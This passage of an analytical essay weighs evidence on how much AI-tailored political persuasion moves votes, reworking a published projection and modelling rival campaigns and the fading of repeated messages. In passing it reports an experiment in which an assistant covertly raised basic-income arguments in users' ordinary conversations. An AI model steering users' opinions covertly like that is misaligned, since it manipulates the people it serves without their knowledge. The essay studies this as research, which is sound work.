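Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections. The large effects many predicted for 2024 did not appear, and Simon and Altay expect the reasons to last. Party loyalty and social background shape votes more than messages do, and campaigns struggle to reach the voters they want. Advertising for consumer goods also tends to have small effects. *Don't Panic (Yet)* cites a meta-analysis of 751 estimates in which 1 percent more advertising raised sales by an average of only 0.12 percent.

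Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024) reviewed the early experiments in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* GPT-3's messages had raised support for a smoking ban or stricter gun laws by about 2 to 4 percent, but none of the three studies that compared targeted with untargeted AI messages found a significant difference in attitudes. The reviewers concluded that the main potential of models, for now, was to write messages cheaply and about as well as human writers. They were less sceptical about conversations with models, which campaigns might soon use to canvass on an unprecedented scale.

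By September 2026 Simon, one of the sceptics, had accepted that AI systems persuade people well. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and attention the difficult one. Tadepalli goes further and argues that if every campaign had access to superhuman persuasion, we would already see its effects in the real world, and we don't. But nobody could detect a half-point effect in an election result, and if every campaign has the technology, the effects partly cancel.

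### Comparison, outcome, audience and opponent

The two sides can quote very different numbers from the same experiment. In Hackenburg and Margetts' 2023 study, GPT-4's tailored messages moved opinion 4.8 points compared with no message, but 1.4 points less than the same model's general message. A campaign deciding whether to tailor its messages needs the second comparison, because the first measures the gain from sending a message instead of none.

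The forecasts and measurements also use different outcomes. Simchon and colleagues measured how persuasive an ad seems. They cite a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and attitudes, which means the ratings account for only about 17 percent of the variation in attitudes. None of the studies behind the projection measured votes.

The audience makes a larger difference. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, one paid conversation moved opinion about ten times as much as covert arguments during ordinary use. The covert assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations.

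Finally, most experiments test one side's messages without any from the opponent, but in real campaigns both sides usually advertise. In the 2026 midterms, Democrats spent about $93 on ads for every $100 that Republicans spent.

### Reworking the 2,490

Simple arithmetic comes close to reproducing Simchon and colleagues' projection. If openness follows a bell curve among both readers and ads, the typical mismatch between them is about 0.95 standard deviations. Each standard deviation of mismatch lowered ratings by up to 0.08 points on the five-point scale, so a perfect match adds almost 0.08 points. The researchers counted people as persuaded if their rating was above 3, so someone whose rating rises from 2.95 to 3.03 counts. If ratings average 2.6, as similar ads did for Carrella and colleagues, and have a standard deviation of 1.1, a shift of 0.08 raises about 2,600 people in 100,000 above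 3, close to the published figure.

Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Change to the projection | People persuaded per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 2,490 |
| Compare with an ad pitched at the average reader, instead of an arbitrary ad | 1,760 |
| Count people as persuaded from a rating of 4, instead of 3 | 1,200 |
| Convert ratings into attitudes | 1,020 |
| Use the effect of ChatGPT's ads, instead of existing ones | 930 |
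| Show the ads in a campaign, instead of a paid survey | 500 |
| Let an equally large rival do the same | 0 |

An ad written for the average reader is typically only 0.67 standard deviations away from any given reader, which leaves less for matching to improve. Multiplying the effect by 0.41 to convert ratings into attitudes is generous, because it assumes that a better rating causes the change in attitude. The published figure also seems to use the matching effect of 0.08 points for existing ads, but the effect for ChatGPT's ads was 0.03 points. The campaign row assumes that a campaign achieves a fifth of the effect measured in a survey.

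Changing the comparison, the attitude measure, the writer and the audience together reduces the estimated gain from matching to about 54 votes per 100,000 people. That estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. For the state legislative candidate who reaches 200,000 voters, it means roughly 110 votes, compared with the 1,000 that the best single video gained. The candidate can buy votes through extra reach at $100 each, so matching is worth up to $11,000. Testing two videos on two groups costs $5,000, which leaves about 3 cents per voter to find out each voter's personality.

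The published figure of 11,405 reflects an even less realistic choice, because it compares perfect matching with sending each voter the ad that suits them least.

### When the opponent tests too

In the earlier calculation with free variants and a spread of 0.51, a campaign with $1 million gained 5,000 votes with one untested ad and 8,240 with the best of thirty. A campaign with $500,000 gained 2,500 and 3,860, respectively. If neither candidate's ads affect how well the other's work, the lead from advertising is the difference between the two candidates' gains.

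| Lead of the $1 million campaign, in votes | Rival has $1 million | Rival has $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither tests | 0 | 2,500 |
| Only the $1 million campaign tests | 3,240 | 5,740 |
| Only the rival tests | −3,240 | 1,140 |
| Both test | 0 | 4,380 |

Between equal campaigns everything cancels. Each still has to test, because a campaign that doesn't falls 3,240 votes behind.

When both campaigns test their ads, the richer one's lead grows, here by 75 percent, because it airs its better ad more often. The poorer campaign would prefer that neither tested, but if the richer one does, testing too reduces the poorer one's margin of defeat. Even if the richer campaign's second $500,000 bought half as many votes as its first, its lead would still grow from 1,250 votes to about 2,300.

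Cheap variants help the poorer campaign more in percentage terms, but it still falls further behind. The gap between the two campaigns, which decides elections, grows from 3,790 votes when a variant costs $15,000 to 4,380 when variants are free.

Olejnik, who has written about AI persuasion in elections, expects everyone involved to use these tools soon, which would make access equal. Access wasn't equal in 2026, when Republican advertisers accounted for 88 percent of known spending on AI-made ads. A campaign that adopts a useful method early can therefore gain from it until its rival catches up. After that, the difference in budgets matters more.

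No field study seems to have measured how much the gains from two campaigns' message testing cancel out. The television study by Sides and colleagues comes closest. It estimated the effect of airing more ads than the opponent, and by that measure equal numbers of equally good ads give neither side an advantage. The 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram removed both parties' ads at once, so its result for vote choice mostly reflects the effect that remained after the two sides' ads offset each other.

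The simple subtraction in the table may also be wrong. Baum and colleagues cite research suggesting that repeated exposure to opposing arguments can undermine persuasion altogether. In that case, both campaigns' ads lose effect, and the richer campaign's lead is smaller than in the table.

Formal work on rival persuaders has focused on other questions. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models two elites who can reshape public opinion as AI makes persuasion cheaper. An elite that expects its rival to reshape opinion next has reason to move it to a position the rival will find hard to change, which can raise or lower polarisation. The model covers what public opinion elites want in the long run and does not estimate votes.

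Fung and Lessig's main worry was that voters would choose between candidates on the basis of messages written by machines with no political ideas. That could happen even if Clogger's and Dogger's effects cancelled out.

### Do tiny gains decide close races?

Forecasters most often reply, correctly, that even small effects can matter in a close election, and Velez and colleagues say the same about their own result. Six votes decided a House race in Iowa in 2020, and a gain of 54 per 100,000 would have been more than enough to reverse the result.

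But a campaign doesn't know in advance that its race will be that close. If the polls are level and the final margin has a standard deviation of 6 points, a gain of 2.49 points changes the winner about 16 percent of the time, and a gain of 0.054 points does so in about one race in 280. Across hundreds of races, the smaller gain will occasionally change a winner, but so will anything else that moves a few votes.

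A close race doesn't favour tailoring over other spending. Every extra vote is worth more there, however the campaign gets it, so the cheapest way of gaining votes is still the best. Close races also attract the most money and testing from both parties, so more of each side's gain cancels out than in a race where the opponent barely advertises.

### Do small effects add up?

Clogger would send messages for months, whereas most experiments test one. Whether the effects build up depends on how fast each one fades. If a share s of an effect survives until the next message and every message works as well as the first, the total approaches

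effect of one message ÷ (1 − s)

however long the campaign continues. If half the effect survives a week, weekly messages can never do more than double the effect of one. If everything fades within a week, as it did with Rick Perry's television ads, repetition adds nothing.

The evidence most favourable to forecasts of large effects comes from a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which people were paid to discuss social media with an assistant that took a positive view of it. The conversation moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. At that rate, about 84 percent of the effect survives each week, so weekly conversations could build up to about six times the effect of one.

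Repeated messages probably don't all work as well as the first, however. Baum and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a second dose of partisan news added a smaller effect than the first, and another study in which repetition added nothing. Their own test of repetition was too small to settle the question.

The covert effect didn't grow over seven weekly surveys in the main experiment by Velez and colleagues. The estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations, and none was clearly different from zero. The experiment is a weak test of heavy repetition, though, because people in the covert group averaged only two or three conversations that mentioned basic income.

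Simon and Altay answer the repetition argument with the Acronym experiment, in which eight months of ads barely changed turnout. But the experiment can't show whether the ads changed whom people voted for.

Repetition can also backfire. People tend to believe claims they have heard before, but *Don't Panic (Yet)* cites a study in which repeating Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans believe them more and Democrats believe them less.

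### Can a machine learn from how voters behave?

Fung and Lessig's machine would improve throughout the campaign by learning which messages change votes. Models do learn from feedback, as the experiments on Facebook ad text and British conversations showed.

Because the ballot is secret, Clogger could not observe which of its messages changed a vote. It could survey people, at the usual price, but testing one message at a time would be impossible for small effects. Detecting an effect of 0.0002 percentage points on a yes-or-no vote, by the usual standard, would take about a trillion people per message. Pooling thousands of messages could show, for example, that those about prices do better than those about crime, but campaigns can already learn that from a survey.

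Campaigns get replies, clicks and donations for free within hours, so they are likely to train a system like Clogger on them. But most of this feedback comes from supporters, and the British petition experiments suggest that getting supporters to act takes different messages from changing minds. A system trained this way would probably become very good at raising money, but not necessarily at persuading voters.
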